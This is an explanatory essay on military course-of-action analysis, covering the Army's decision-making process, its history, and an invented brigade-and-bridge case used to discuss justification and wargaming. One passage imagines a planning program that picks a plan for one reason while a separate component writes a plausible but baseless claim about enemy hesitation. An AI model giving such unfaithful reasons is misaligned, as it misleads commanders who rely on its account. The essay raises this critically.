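# Course-of-action analysis in military planning and the justification it requires of a machine recommendation

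## How a military staff chooses a plan

In course-of-action analysis, a military headquarters devises several ways to carry out a mission, tests them against what the enemy might do, compares them and adopts one. Each of these ways, called a course of action (COA), specifies who does what, when, where and why. American soldiers also use "COA analysis" more narrowly for the testing alone, which they more often call wargaming. The U.S. Army does all of this through a seven-step method called the military decision-making process (MDMP), and its allies plan in much the same way.

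A commander is the officer who holds authority over a unit and answers for what it does. A colonel normally commands a brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers. Commanders at battalion level and above have a staff of officers who gather information, work out plans and write orders, but do not command the fighting units. An executive officer, or in larger headquarters a chief of staff, directs their work. The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) has separate sections for coordinating officers, who run broad fields such as intelligence, operations and supply; special staff officers, who bring a technical skill such as bomb disposal; and personal staff officers, such as the chaplain and the legal adviser, who answer directly to the commander. The commander therefore bases decisions on analysis done mostly by people who have no authority to decide. Much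 of the procedure makes sense as a way for the staff to explain their reasons to the commander.

When an order arrives, each staff section already has a running estimate, a record of the facts and assumptions relevant to its field, which it updates during and after planning. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) includes a drill for making this record useful, using a table with one column for a fact, one for what it implies and one for what to do about it. In the worked example, a brigade has 200,000 gallons of fuel, which means it can manoeuvre for only another 24 hours. The staff should therefore ask higher headquarters for 400,000 gallons more and draw a line beyond which the brigade will not advance, in case the fuel does not arrive. Anyone who questions that line can use the table to trace it back to the fuel figures and check the arithmetic.

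When a fact is missing, the staff makes an assumption. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), an assumption must be logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue, and planners may not assume away a serious problem such as an enemy capability. If an assumption turns out to be false, the staff needs a branch, which is a prepared change to the plan. In *MDMP & Risk*, Barton (2025) draws on an Army major's experience of staff work to add a stricter test, under which the staff leaves out any assumption that poses neither a challenge nor an opportunity. Barton's reason is that a long list of harmless assumptions hides the few that could make the operation fail.

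### The seven steps

The names of the steps below are the Army's.

1. Receipt of mission. The staff assembles, updates its running estimates and works out how much time it has; the product is a planning timeline, the commander's first guidance and a warning order that lets subordinate units begin to prepare.
2. Mission analysis. The staff establishes what the task demands and what stands in the way; the product is a restated mission, together with the commander's intent, guidance for planning and the evaluation criteria for comparing plans later.
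3. COA development. The product is a set of COAs, each with a sketch and a written statement, that have passed five screening tests.
4. COA analysis. The staff wargames each COA against enemy replies; the product is a set of corrected COAs and a record of the decisions that the commander may face in carrying them out.
5. COA comparison. The product is a recommendation, which the staff often supports with a decision matrix, a table that scores each COA on each criterion.
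6. COA approval. The staff gives the commander a decision briefing; the product is a COA that the commander has accepted, perhaps with changes.
7. Orders production, dissemination and transition. The product is an operation order, which the planners hand over to the people who will carry it out.

Staffs normally take the steps in this order but go back when they learn something that calls earlier work into question. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that when a staff does not know the steps well, early errors cause more and more trouble as planning goes on. For example, a staff that misreads its mission in step 2 and does not go back to correct the error can recommend the wrong course of action even if it wargames flawlessly in step 4.

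In its guide to the MDMP, the U.S. Army calls the process a means to an end and ranks the commander's decisions above it. The Army also judges a plan by whether it helps people act effectively when something unforeseen happens, not by whether events follow it. This unusual standard is demanding because a plan can hardly help people adapt if they do not know why it was designed as it was.

Divisions, the formations above brigades, still work this way. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a January 2026 lessons-learned paper on large-scale combat operations, matches a division's regular meetings to the steps. The daily battle update serves as a short mission analysis, and the commander can approve a COA at the plans update.

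### Where the process came from

The MDMP grew out of the simpler "estimate of the situation", in which a commander surveyed the problem and reached a decision. According to Shoffner's *The Military Decision-Making Process*, a monograph written at the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies in 1999–2000, the first documented American case was the estimate Baron von Steuben prepared for George Washington before the attack on Stony Point in the Revolutionary War. Few other generals took up the method. The Prussians meanwhile built a formal staff system because, according to Shoffner, the death of Frederick the Great had shown them how much they depended on one man's genius. They wanted a procedure that well-trained officers of ordinary ability could follow. Captain Eben Swift brought an adaptation of it to the Army's school at Fort Leavenworth in the 1890s, Captain Roger Fitch wrote it up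 in 1909, and the Army included extracts in its Field Service Regulations in 1910.

A 1932 staff manual divided the estimate into five paragraphs: the mission, the opposing forces, the enemy's situation, one's own situation and the decision. The officer already had to write down the plans open to the enemy and to himself, and analyse both, before reaching a decision. (Shoffner calls this manual FM 101-5, but it was published as the *Staff Officers' Field Manual*, and the number belongs to the editions from 1940 onward.) The 1940 edition made analysis and comparison separate stages. In 1960 the Army gave the process its present name and specified the staff's part in it for the first time.

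According to Shoffner, the 1977 edition described military decisions as "dynamic, subjective and hurried" and reduced the analytical method to something like a training aid. The deliberate method returned five years later. All seven steps appear on the cover of the U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, the 1997 edition of FM 101-5. Shoffner criticized that edition in the monograph, arguing that step-by-step analysis was poorly suited to tactical planning.

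The Army has published its MDMP doctrine under more than one manual number. Chapter 9 of the 2014 FM 6-0 covers the MDMP, and an April 2016 amendment corrected errors in the chapter's instructions for weighting evaluation criteria. Stenson (2022), in *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*, reported that two doctrine writers, Doug Keeler and Will Rogers, had moved the planning material into a revived FM 5-0 in 2022 to give planners their own manual. The new FM 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production* (U.S. Army, 2022), replaced six chapters and four appendices of FM 6-0. The Army issued a further edition in November 2024. *Integración de la Inteligencia Artificial en la planificación*, an article that reproduces the overview figure from the 2024 edition, still lists seven steps, from receipt of mission to orders production.

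American joint headquarters, which command units from several services, follow the seven steps of Joint Publication 5-0. These run from planning initiation to writing a plan or order and match the Army's steps almost one for one. NATO's doctrine, AJP-5 Edition B, also has seven steps: planning initiation, mission analysis, COA development, COA analysis, COA validation and comparison, the commander's decision, and development of the operation plan. The processes differ mostly in scale. NATO wrote its version chiefly for headquarters that run whole campaigns, so its planners also have to consider allied governments, civilian agencies and public opinion. In all three processes, the staff develops several COAs and judges them by the same tests, and the commander chooses one.

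### A brigade and a bridge

An invented case illustrates the tests. At noon, a division orders one of its brigades to seize a road bridge within 24 hours so that the rest of the division can cross the river behind it. A small enemy force guards the bridge, and a stronger armoured reserve waits in a town to the north. The brigade's intelligence officer thinks the reserve will most likely defend the town. Its most dangerous option is to drive south into the brigade's side while the brigade is strung out on the road. Staffs prepare for at least the most likely and the most dangerous enemy COAs.

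The commander begins with intent, a short statement of what the operation is for and what the situation should be when it ends. Barton divides intent into a broad purpose, key tasks and an end state. Here the purpose is to get the division across the river. The key tasks are to take the bridge intact and hold both ends. The end state is a brigade on both banks, still strong enough to repel a counterattack while the division crosses.

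None of this specifies a route, and Barton advises commanders to leave it out, since a subordinate whose planned route is no longer available needs to know what to do instead. In his example, the D-Day airborne landings, very few units landed where they should have, but they still blocked the approaches to Utah Beach and captured the causeway exits. He also insists that an end state must be definite. He thinks "minimize collateral damage" fails because no two officers will agree on whether it allows them to blow up a bridge or return fire in a town.

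The staff then develops two COAs. In COA North, the brigade leaves at midnight by the main road. One battalion storms the bridge, a second crosses and holds the far bank, and a third follows in reserve. The brigade should have the bridge by six in the morning, but its northern flank is exposed to the enemy reserve for most of the way. COA South gives the three battalions the same jobs and the same midnight start, but sends them along forest tracks behind a ridge that shields them from the enemy reserve. They should have the bridge by ten, two hours before the deadline.

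Before wargaming, the staff checks every candidate COA against pass-or-fail screening criteria. Under NATO's rules, the staff must repair or drop a COA that fails any of them and may not show it to the commander. A suitable COA accomplishes the mission within the commander's guidance. A night raid that captures the bridge and withdraws before dawn would be unsuitable because the division could not cross. A feasible COA is possible with the available time, space and resources. A plan to cross downstream on a floating bridge is not feasible if that bridge is two days' drive away.

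A COA is acceptable if its expected result is worth the likely losses and other harm. Suppose that a head-on assault in daylight would probably take the bridge but destroy half the brigade's infantry. The assault is feasible and may even fit the letter of the mission, but a commander could reasonably reject it because of the losses. NATO's list of what to weigh includes casualties, resources, harm to others, effects on society and even media reaction. No measurement settles whether the result is worth all this, and a staff officer who marks a COA "acceptable" is predicting what the commander would accept. North raises the same difficulty in a milder form. The staff marks it acceptable because they think the commander would run the risk to the flank, but the commander may disagree.

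Checking a course of action (COA) for completeness is a more clerical task. *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, a summary sheet for planners from the Marine Corps Association, defines a complete COA as one that addresses all the tasks. NATO asks whether the COA answers who, what, when, where, why and, to a limited extent, how. For example, a plan is incomplete if it assigns a battalion to storm a bridge but nobody to hold it afterwards.

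Unlike the other tests, the last one, that a COA be distinguishable, requires comparing it with other COAs. NATO calls this exclusivity and asks whether a COA varies enough from the others to bring out its comparative advantages and disadvantages. A third option identical to North except that the tanks travel second in the column would fail, because it would not give the commander a real additional choice. North and South pass because they make different trade-offs between speed and safety. When a situation demands immediate action, a NATO commander may waive the requirement for alternatives and direct the staff to develop a single COA.

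The brigade is also short of time, though not quite as short. NATO's rule of thumb is that a headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time to reach the commander's decision, leaving the rest for subordinates to plan and prepare. Both courses of action start at midnight, twelve hours after the order came in, so the brigade staff has about four hours, until four in the afternoon, to test both plans, compare them and get a decision. *Integración de la Inteligencia Artificial en la planificación* argues for artificial intelligence on the grounds that the seven steps often need more time than a staff has, so the staff considers too few of the actions either side might take.

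Suppose the brigade has a planning program. At one o'clock, after searching thousands of variations, it returns a single line saying that North is optimal. The program may well be right. The commander has three hours left to decide, and the staff is still considering South. What else does the process require before the brigade can take the northern road?

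## What it means to justify a course of action

To justify a COA is to give reasons, which someone else can check, for adopting it rather than the alternatives, given the commander's purposes. "North is optimal" does not justify sending the brigade along the northern road, because it gives no reason and leaves out both South and the commander's wish that the brigade still be able to repel a counterattack after taking the bridge.

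A reason here means a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. Philosophers call such reasons normative and distinguish them from motivating reasons, which are the reasons a person actually acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but the ministers may have voted for it because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Most normative reasons are also *pro tanto*, meaning that they count to some extent but other reasons can outweigh them. North's four-hour lead is a reason to choose it, and its open flank is a reason not to. To justify choosing North, the staff must show why the four-hour lead matters more than the open flank.

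Reasons can be checked even when they are kept from the public. Ashley Deeks, in *Secret Reason-Giving*, a law article on classified national security decisions, argues that officials who write out their reasons for other officials get much of the benefit of public reason-giving, including more careful decisions. A brigade's plan is also secret, but the commander, the rest of the staff and perhaps the division can check it.

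### Four things that resemble a justification

An explanation of a system describes how it produced its output. If the planning program's objective function, the score it is built to maximize, depends only on the hours until the brigade holds the bridge, then "North scored highest because it arrives first" is a true and complete explanation. But it justifies North only if the commander wants speed above everything else, and this commander does not. Similarly, Othello's belief that Desdemona has been unfaithful explains why he kills her but does not justify the murder.

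A record of past reliability is evidence about the source of a recommendation. If the program had picked the better plan in nine exercises out of ten, the commander would have some grounds for thinking North is better than South. But the record would have supported South just as strongly if the program had printed "South", and the commander could not learn from it why North is better or what change in the situation would make South the better plan. A later section considers whether a good enough record could replace reasons.

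A commander may be persuaded by bad reasons or unmoved by good ones, so the commander's reaction cannot settle whether the staff has justified the plan. The philosopher John Rawls, whom Deeks quotes, described justification as "argument addressed to those who disagree with us". For the brigade, this suggests a practical test in which the officer who most favours South checks the case for North for false figures and missing drawbacks.

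Accountability means answering for a decision. The colonel answers for the brigade whether the staff has argued well, badly or not at all, and a lieutenant who will never answer for the operation can still give a good argument for it. Naming a responsible officer therefore does not supply missing reasons for a plan, although an officer who expects to answer for the plan, in law or to a superior, has a strong motive to ask for them.

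### Why this rather than that

The phrase "rather than the alternatives" is an important part of the definition. In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton studied questions of the form "Why this rather than that?", where the "that" is called the foil. In one of his examples, the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. Lewis wanted to visit a place where he had good friends, which helped cause him to go to Monash but does not explain why he chose it over Oxford, where he also had good friends. An invitation from Monash does explain the choice, if Oxford did not also invite him. On Lipton's account, a good answer cites a cause that made the difference between what happened and the foil.

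Lipton's condition concerns the causes of events, but it also applies to reasons for a choice. "North takes the bridge before the noon deadline" is true and is a reason for choosing North, but not for choosing it over South, which also meets the deadline. The staff could list many such statements, for example that each battalion has a clear task, that the brigade starts in darkness or that a reserve follows, without favouring either plan. Arriving at six instead of ten does distinguish the two plans.

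Lipton also rejected a looser rule that Lewis himself had proposed, under which it is enough to cite a cause of the actual event that would not have been a cause of the foil. If both universities had invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still satisfy this rule, since it would not have brought him to Oxford, but it would not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. Staff officers can make the same mistake. They might favor North over South because the main road leads to the bridge and only North uses that road. But South uses the forest tracks, which also lead to the bridge. A feature found in only one plan is not a reason to prefer that plan until someone has checked the other plan for a counterpart.

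A good answer also depends on the foil. Arriving at six is a reason to choose North over South, but it would be a reason against North if the alternative were a helicopter assault that could land at four. If the staff names no foil, the question becomes "Why North rather than something else?", which can hardly be answered because it does not specify what the brigade would have done instead. Lipton similarly notes that when we ask why an event happened rather than not, it is usually unclear what else would have been different.

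This is why a justification needs real alternatives. The program searched thousands of variations, but if all of them used the main road, the search has no bearing on the choice between North and South. The distinguishability test has the same purpose, because a near-copy of North is useless as a foil. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) adds that the foil should represent the decision-maker's own reasoning, so that the explanation addresses that person's likely mistake. If the colonel is thinking of South, the program has to explain why it chose North over South. The paper also separates contrastive explanations from counterfactual ones, which describe the small change in the inputs that would have changed the output. A counterfactual explanation such as "The program would have chosen South if the road were ten kilometres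 longer" can show the colonel how close the decision was without showing what is good about North.

Considerable psychological evidence supports contrastive explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another. He found that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, expect one or two selected causes rather than all of them, and find bare probabilities less satisfying than causes. A commander would probably get more from "the reserve cannot reach the road before five" than from "North succeeds in 80 per cent of runs". But Miller describes the explanations people give and accept, and he notes that bias affects which causes they select. A program that followed his advice perfectly could still present the two most appealing facts about North and omit the open flank.

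The commander has to choose between plans, so the staff's justification must compare them. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) records an objection from David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that all causal explanation is contrastive and argues that traditional theories could accommodate contrasts anyway. He may be right about explanation in general, but the staff would still need to compare the plans. Lipton leaves open the harder problem of what to say when several differences favor different plans. North and South differ in this way, and the staff must decide how many hours a safer flank is worth.

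### Finding a plan and supporting it

The definition so far does not require the program to disclose how it arrived at North. Hans Reichenbach (1938) gave the standard reason for leaving that out in *Experience and Prediction*. Real thinking is vague and skips steps, he observed, and mathematicians find a theorem in one way and present it to others in another. He argued that a theory of knowledge examines a "rational reconstruction", an orderly chain of steps that could support the result, whether or not anyone's mind followed it. He called the setting in which a result is found the context of discovery, and the setting in which it is supported the context of justification. Richardson, in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, points out that the idea was much older than the names.

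Philosophers still disagree about where to draw the line between discovery and justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, most now distinguish conceiving a theory from determining how well the evidence supports it, though the two need not happen one after the other. Older writers such as Francis Bacon thought that a sound method of discovery also proved its results. Some planning programs come close to this ideal. If a program finds plan North by ruling out every other plan in its search space, it has also shown that none of them scores higher. The colonel still needs a reason to base the decision on that score.

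For the most part, though, a staff can treat the program as it would treat a captain with a hunch. Suppose the program gives three claims in support of North: the main road can carry tanks, the column can reach the bridge by six, and the forest tracks would take four hours longer. An engineer can check the road, and an operations officer can calculate both march times. If the claims hold, they support North to the same degree whether the program found the plan by exhaustive search or by picking routes at random. Similarly, the ministers' shares don't make the drinks tax any less effective at reducing obesity.

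Frederick Schauer's *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009) describes the Legal Realists, who held that judges often sense the right outcome first and look for legal support afterwards. On that view, a written opinion defends the decision rather than reporting how the judge reached it. The defence still constrains the judge, since other people can test it against statutes and earlier cases. Judges say that a judgment "will not write" when they cannot find acceptable reasons for the outcome they had in mind.

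Suppose the program also claims that the enemy commander will hesitate for two hours before sending the reserve south. No engineer can inspect that, and the staff cannot test it before four o'clock, so its weight depends on the program's judgement. It therefore matters whether the reason is faithful, meaning that it really influenced the recommendation. If the program estimated the delay and used the estimate in choosing North, the staff can ask how good its earlier estimates were and whether North would still be the better choice if the delay were one hour. But the program may have chosen North for its arrival time alone, and a separate component may then have written a plausible sentence about the enemy. In that case no estimate lies behind the two hours, and the claim gives a colonel no grounds for expecting the delay. Researchers have tested language models for this fault, and their results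 appear later, with the trials of planning systems.

The distinction between reasons that need only be checkable and reasons that must also be faithful is not entirely sharp. Every claim the program makes about the road could be true even if it left out the state of the northern flank, and checking those claims would not reveal the omission. The staff finds it by working through South as well and asking what South offers that North lacks, which is another use for a real alternative. The same standard applies to people. An intelligence officer who predicts two hours of hesitation is also asking for trust, and may also have settled on the conclusion before finding reasons for it.

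### What a reason commits its giver to

A reason is nearly always more general than the decision it supports. In Schauer's example, a man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry it on other days with the same forecast. Someone who gives to one charity because it feeds starving children should expect a request from the next charity that does so. The giver may have grounds to refuse, such as that the second charity is wasteful or the money has run out, but must now explain the refusal. In his 1995 article "Giving Reasons", which Deeks quotes, Schauer wrote that even in conversation "we make prima facie commitments to future decisions" in this way.

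Courts sometimes give a reason for a decision without keeping the commitment to apply it in later cases. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce private agreements that barred buyers by race, because enforcement by a court turns private discrimination into action by the state. Applied consistently, that reason would also have covered wills and trespass cases, but the Court declined to extend it to them. Schauer notes that critics call a decision unprincipled when the court will not apply its own reason to later cases.

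If the brigade staff recommends North because saving four hours is worth an open flank, it commits itself to a view of how much time is worth. It may prefer the slower route next week, when facing a similar river and a similar reserve, but it must then point to a difference between the cases. The staff must also reopen the question if its reason no longer holds. If it chose North because it expected the reserve to stay in its town, it must reconsider when scouts see the reserve moving at nine that evening. Calling a plan "optimal" without giving a reason makes no such commitment, so nobody can tell which news should reopen the question. When a program makes the recommendation, the staff can test the commitment by changing the case slightly and checking whether the recommendation still fits the stated reason. A program that cites the safety of the flank for one plan and ignores it for the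 next has probably not given its real reason.

### Four cases

Suppose the colonel sends the brigade north because he dislikes forests, and nobody considers the enemy reserve. The reserve happens to have run out of fuel, and the brigade takes the bridge at six without trouble. Philosophers disagree about cases in which people do not know the relevant facts, such as a host serving a cake without knowing it is poisoned. "Perspectivists" think the host may be justified, because justification depends on what a person knows or believes. "Objectivists" think only the facts count, so they could say the empty fuel tanks made going north the right choice. But the plan succeeded by luck, and the empty tanks did not justify it in the sense used here, because nobody had given them as a reason and nobody could have checked them.

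A well-reasoned plan can fail. Suppose the staff chooses South after engineers have walked the tracks and found them firm, but an unforecast storm washes the tracks out overnight and the brigade misses its deadline. The choice was still justified by what the staff knew and could have found out in the time available. The failure is a good reason to re-examine the argument, which might show that the engineers had skipped the lowest stretch. That would be a flaw in the reasoning even if the storm had never come.

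A briefing can win approval for a poor plan. Suppose an eloquent major presents a daylight assault on a bridge alongside a deliberately weak alternative, and omits the estimate that half the infantry will be lost. If the colonel approves the assault, the brigade has its orders, but the plan is no better justified than before. Any officer who asked for the casualty estimate would find the flaw in the major's argument.

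Suppose the program recommends North, and North really is the better plan. Good reasons for North then exist, but the colonel has none of them. Institutions do accept some verdicts without reasons. Juries give none, and in the term that began in October 2006 the Supreme Court received 8,922 petitions and decided only 73 cases with full opinions, usually turning the rest away without explanation. But juries and courts have the authority to decide, and a planning program does not. If the staff treats the program's answer as a suggestion, works out the march times and the risk to the flank, and finds that North beats South, then the staff has justified a plan that the program found.

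### Which steps are about reasons

Much of the military decision-making process (MDMP) fits the definition closely. Staff develop distinguishable courses of action (COAs), which provide the alternatives for comparison. The evaluation criteria are fixed before the wargame, so no one can choose them to suit a favoured COA. Written assumptions, the wargame and the decision briefing all allow others to check the staff's reasons.

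Other requirements are meant for coordination rather than justification. The Center for Army Lessons Learned values the process partly because it gives the staff a structure for working together and producing a coordinated plan, and the warning order and planning timeline serve that end. The Army's staff reference guide, *ATP 5-0.2-1*, includes an example synchronization matrix, which is a table of what each part of the brigade does at each stage of the operation, and an example decision matrix a few pages later. The decision matrix helps to show why the commander should prefer one COA. The staff uses the synchronization matrix to keep two battalions from arriving at the same crossroads at once, and would need it even if the division had dictated the route.

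A few planning products help both to justify a plan and to carry it out. Commander's intent gives the staff the purposes that its reasons must serve, and it guides subordinates when the plan breaks down. Deeks describes the same two uses in a hypothetical deployment to Mali, where officers who know why the president sent them can better decide where and how to place their troops. A program that produced a flawless synchronization matrix for North would save the brigade staff hours of work, but the colonel would still not know why the brigade should avoid the forest tracks.

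## Testing a plan by wargaming it

Both of the brigade's COAs have passed screening, but screening barely accounts for how the enemy might respond. In wargaming, the fourth step of the MDMP, the staff plays through each COA on a map while one of its officers acts as the enemy commander and tries to defeat it. The staff then fixes whatever went wrong. Wargaming shows what each plan depends on, which the commander needs to know before weighing the reasons for North or South, but it does not settle the choice between them.

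In *Wargaming*, Guyer, Rovzar and Sprang (2021) complain that Army units often misunderstand this step or do it poorly for lack of time. They add that the Army's 2014 manual gives no practical examples of tools that would help.

### Preparing the game

The U.S. Army's 2014 manual sets out the preparations in order. The staff first gathers its tools, chiefly a map, the finished COA sketches, the running estimates and unit markers. It then lists every friendly unit that could take part. The list stays the same for every COA, so North cannot come out ahead because the staff counted artillery for it but not for South.

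Next the staff reviews its assumptions. *ST101 5* (1996), a student text for American staff officers, tells planners to ask whether each assumption is likely to occur and to drop it if not. It also forbids them to present improbable worst cases. North depends a good deal on the assumption that the enemy reserve needs ninety minutes to reach the crossroads where the road south from the enemy's town meets the main road, a few kilometres short of the bridge.

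The staff then lists the critical events, meaning those that directly affect whether the mission succeeds, and any decision points it already knows about. A decision point is a place and time at which the commander expects to make a key choice. For North, the critical events are the assault on the bridge, the crossing and any move by the enemy reserve. The staff knows of no decision points yet.

The staff must also choose how much of the battlefield to examine, and in what order. In the belt method, it divides the area into strips that span the full width and analyses them one at a time. This suits ground that ridges or rivers cut crosswise, and operations with distinct phases, such as a river crossing. According to the manual, commanders prefer this method because it considers all the forces that affect an event at once. The avenue-in-depth method follows one route from end to end, beginning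 with the main attack. It works for most attacks, and for a defence in which the terrain stops units on neighbouring routes from helping each other. In the box method, the staff studies one critical place closely and assumes that friendly units can cope everywhere else. Staffs use it mainly when they are short of time.

A river crossing calls for the belt method, but the brigade does not have time for it. The U.S. Army's 2020 staff guide allows a moderately trained staff 30 to 45 minutes to describe the starting positions, another 30 to 45 minutes for the first turn, and 30 minutes for each further turn. One turn at brigade level covers six to eight hours of the operation. A single turn for each of two COAs therefore takes two to three hours, and the staff has only three hours to wargame, compare the plans and brief the commander. The executive officer limits the wargame to one turn per COA,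 using the box method, against only the enemy's most dangerous COA. If the enemy reserve stays in its town, as the intelligence officer expects, it does not threaten North anyway.

The staff still has to decide where to draw the box. If it drew a tight one around the bridge, the enemy reserve would start outside it, and the wargame would leave out the main danger to the plan. The executive officer therefore includes the crossroads and the road to the town. The 2020 guide notes another drawback. Because a box covers only part of an operation, the staff has to assume where everyone is when play begins. Here the staff assumes that the column has driven for four hours without a fight.

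The last preparation is choosing how to record the wargame. A staff can write numbered notes keyed to points on the map, or fill in a synchronization matrix, a table of who does what and when. *ST101 5* also allows a plain narrative, which is clear but long and slow to write. Marine Corps University's *5-28 WG Worksheet* provides a worksheet for each move and countermove that planners can lay across the top of the matrix. The 2020 guide advises staffs against filling in the matrix before the wargame, because one change to the plan would then make many cells wrong.

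### Rules against bias

Before play starts, the leader of the wargame explains the rules. Officers should not defend a COA just because they wrote it, or be influenced by what they think the commander wants. They should record advantages and disadvantages as these emerge, instead of reaching a conclusion early and collecting facts to support it. They should reject a COA that fails a screening test during play, though the 2020 guide warns them not to call a plan infeasible over a minor problem. It also tells them not to get frustrated with the intelligence officer for playing the enemy well.

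Another rule forbids the staff to compare COAs during the wargame. The manuals say only that comparison belongs to the next step, but the rule also lets the staff fix each COA before comparing it with the others. Without it, an officer who has just seen North run into trouble will want to point out that South avoids it, and the discussion will drift to South before anyone has repaired North. The staff would then be comparing South with a version of North that nobody intends to use.

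These rules do not remove the conflict of interest. The 2020 guide recommends that the officers who developed the COAs also wargame them, presumably because they know the plans best. Some headquarters have a red team, a group with the training and independence to challenge the staff's thinking, but many brigades would not have one. A facilitator can at least run the game so that the leader can concentrate on the problem. In this brigade, everyone at the map also knows that the planning program chose North, which is a further source of bias.

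### One turn at the bridge

A turn consists of an action by the side with the initiative, a reaction by the other side, and a counteraction by the first side. When friendly forces are defending, the enemy moves first. In the 2014 manual's example, one task force attacks an enemy company on one objective, an enemy company on another objective counterattacks, and a second task force suppresses that company. The staff repeats the cycle until it has worked through the critical event or the commander decides to try another COA.

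The intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and must realistically try to win, because a weak opponent would not properly test the plan. The officer should use every enemy unit that could affect the fight, including any outside the brigade's area.

The turn on North opens at four in the morning with the column on the main road. The operations officer gives the action. First Battalion will storm the bridge and have it by six. Second Battalion will then take two hours to cross and will hold the far bank. Third Battalion, the reserve, will come up at six and take over the near end of the bridge, because First Battalion will have lost soldiers in the assault and will need to regroup. This last task was not in the COA sketch, and the operations officer added it when someone asked who would hold the near end.

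In reaction, the intelligence officer has the enemy hear the column and send its armoured reserve out of town at half past four. The reserve reaches the crossroads at six, just as Second Battalion starts to cross, cuts the road behind the brigade and turns towards the bridge.

The operations officer proposes a counteraction in which Third Battalion, the reserve, blocks the enemy at the crossroads. But the officer keeping the list of units points out that Third Battalion is at the bridge from six o'clock. Second Battalion is crossing the river and First Battalion is recovering from the assault, so no battalion is free to stop the enemy tanks. *ST101 5* recommends keeping a simple list of units so that the staff don't use a unit twice or rely on one that an earlier fight has worn down.

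The staff revises the COA immediately. First Battalion will now hold the near end of the bridge by itself. Third Battalion will wait in a wood between the bridge and the crossroads, free to go to either. The staff could station Third Battalion at the crossroads from the start, but then it could not help if the assault on the bridge went badly. The commander should therefore wait as long as possible before choosing where to send it, and the staff has to work out how long that is.

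According to the 2020 guide, a decision point must leave enough time to collect and pass on the information and to move the troops. The enemy reserve needs 90 minutes to reach the crossroads. The staff allows 15 minutes for a report that the reserve has left to reach the commander, and 45 minutes for Third Battalion to drive from the wood and take up its position. That leaves the commander 30 minutes to decide. If the reserve leaves at 4:30, the commander hears of it at 4:45 and must decide by 5:15.

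All this depends on someone seeing the reserve leave. The staff adds an information requirement, a question the commander needs answered in order to decide: has the enemy reserve left the town towards the south? Nobody had planned to watch the road south before the wargame, so the staff sends scouts to watch it from two o'clock.

The Army's matrix normally has times across the top and units down the side, with further rows for civilians, artillery, engineers and supply. Turned on its side and cut to the essentials, the new entry reads:

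| Time | Enemy reserve | Decision point | First Battalion | Second Battalion | Third Battalion | Scouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 04:30 to 06:00 | Leaves town, drives south to the crossroads | By 05:15: send Third Battalion to the crossroads? | Storms the bridge, then holds the near end | Closes up, ready to cross at 06:00 | Waits in the wood; on order, blocks the crossroads by 06:00 | Watch the road out of town; report by 04:45 if the reserve leaves |

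The staff also copies the decision into a decision support matrix, which lists each decision point with the conditions that call for a decision and the action to take. One entry in the 2020 guide's example commits the reserve if the enemy crosses a certain line and 1st Battalion is down to 60 per cent of its combat power. The brigade's entry commits Third Battalion to the crossroads if the enemy reserve drives south and First Battalion does not need help at the bridge. Under the 2014 manual, a decision point fixes when and where the commander must decide, but not what to decide. Everyone can still see from the entry which news should lead them to reconsider the plan.

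The condition about First Battalion raises another problem, because if the assault stalls while the enemy reserve is moving, the brigade again needs Third Battalion in both places. For that case the staff prepares a branch in which Third Battalion goes to the bridge, while Second Battalion turns back to block the road and crosses later. North allows some delay because the deadline is noon. The 2020 guide suggests giving two-thirds of the available time to branches and later operations and one-third to the basic plan, on the ground that a battle never goes according to plan. This staff has time for one branch before it has to wargame South.

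### Who wins at the crossroads

The turn ends with adjudication, in which the leader rules on what happened. So far the staff has established that Third Battalion can reach the crossroads in time, but not that it can stop the enemy there. Whether it can depends on relative combat power. The Army defines combat power as the total of destructive, constructive and information capabilities that a unit can apply at a given time. According to the 2020 guide, leaders most commonly use a force-ratio calculator, which estimates relative combat power and casualties from each side's strength. They then adjust the result for factors such as morale and weather. Without a calculator they rely on judgement alone.

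For such a calculation, *ST101 5* scores an American infantry battalion in M2 Bradley fighting vehicles as 1.00 and a forty-tank battalion of T-72s as 0.58. If Third Battalion rides in Bradleys and the enemy reserve has two such tank battalions, the ratio is 1 to 1.16. The 2014 manual's table of "historical minimum planning ratios" allows a hasty defence at 1 to 2.5, so Third Battalion should hold. If only half of it arrives in time, the ratio is about 1 to 2.3, which is still within the table's limit, though an experienced officer might well not accept it. Even a ratio comfortably within the limit is little assurance of success, because the manual starts from the premise that defenders have historically had a better than 50 per cent chance against an attacker about three times as strong.

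The Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* criticizes American doctrine for having no formal method of estimating combat power. Under the 2014 manual, planners make a rough estimate of force ratios, but the manual doesn't specify whether to count troops or weapons, or how to get from a ratio to combat power. The Institute finds no clear historical source for the planning ratios and no empirical support for them. Staffs use these estimates to design COAs and then to decide the outcome of the wargame, so an error could affect a plan twice.

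The Army has looked for something better since at least the early 1970s, when its analysts devised a system of weighted scores for equipment and units. The system spread through the Defense Department, which gradually stopped using it officially because the weights were subjective. Staff college workbooks included tables of planning factors through the 1980s and 1990s, and the college built a new spreadsheet calculator in 2012. That calculator estimates losses from force ratios, although the Dupuy Institute cites historical analysis that found no correlation between the two. *ST101 5* prints its unit scores to two decimal places, but it also says that force ratios have no direct relationship to attrition and do not necessarily indicate the chance of success.

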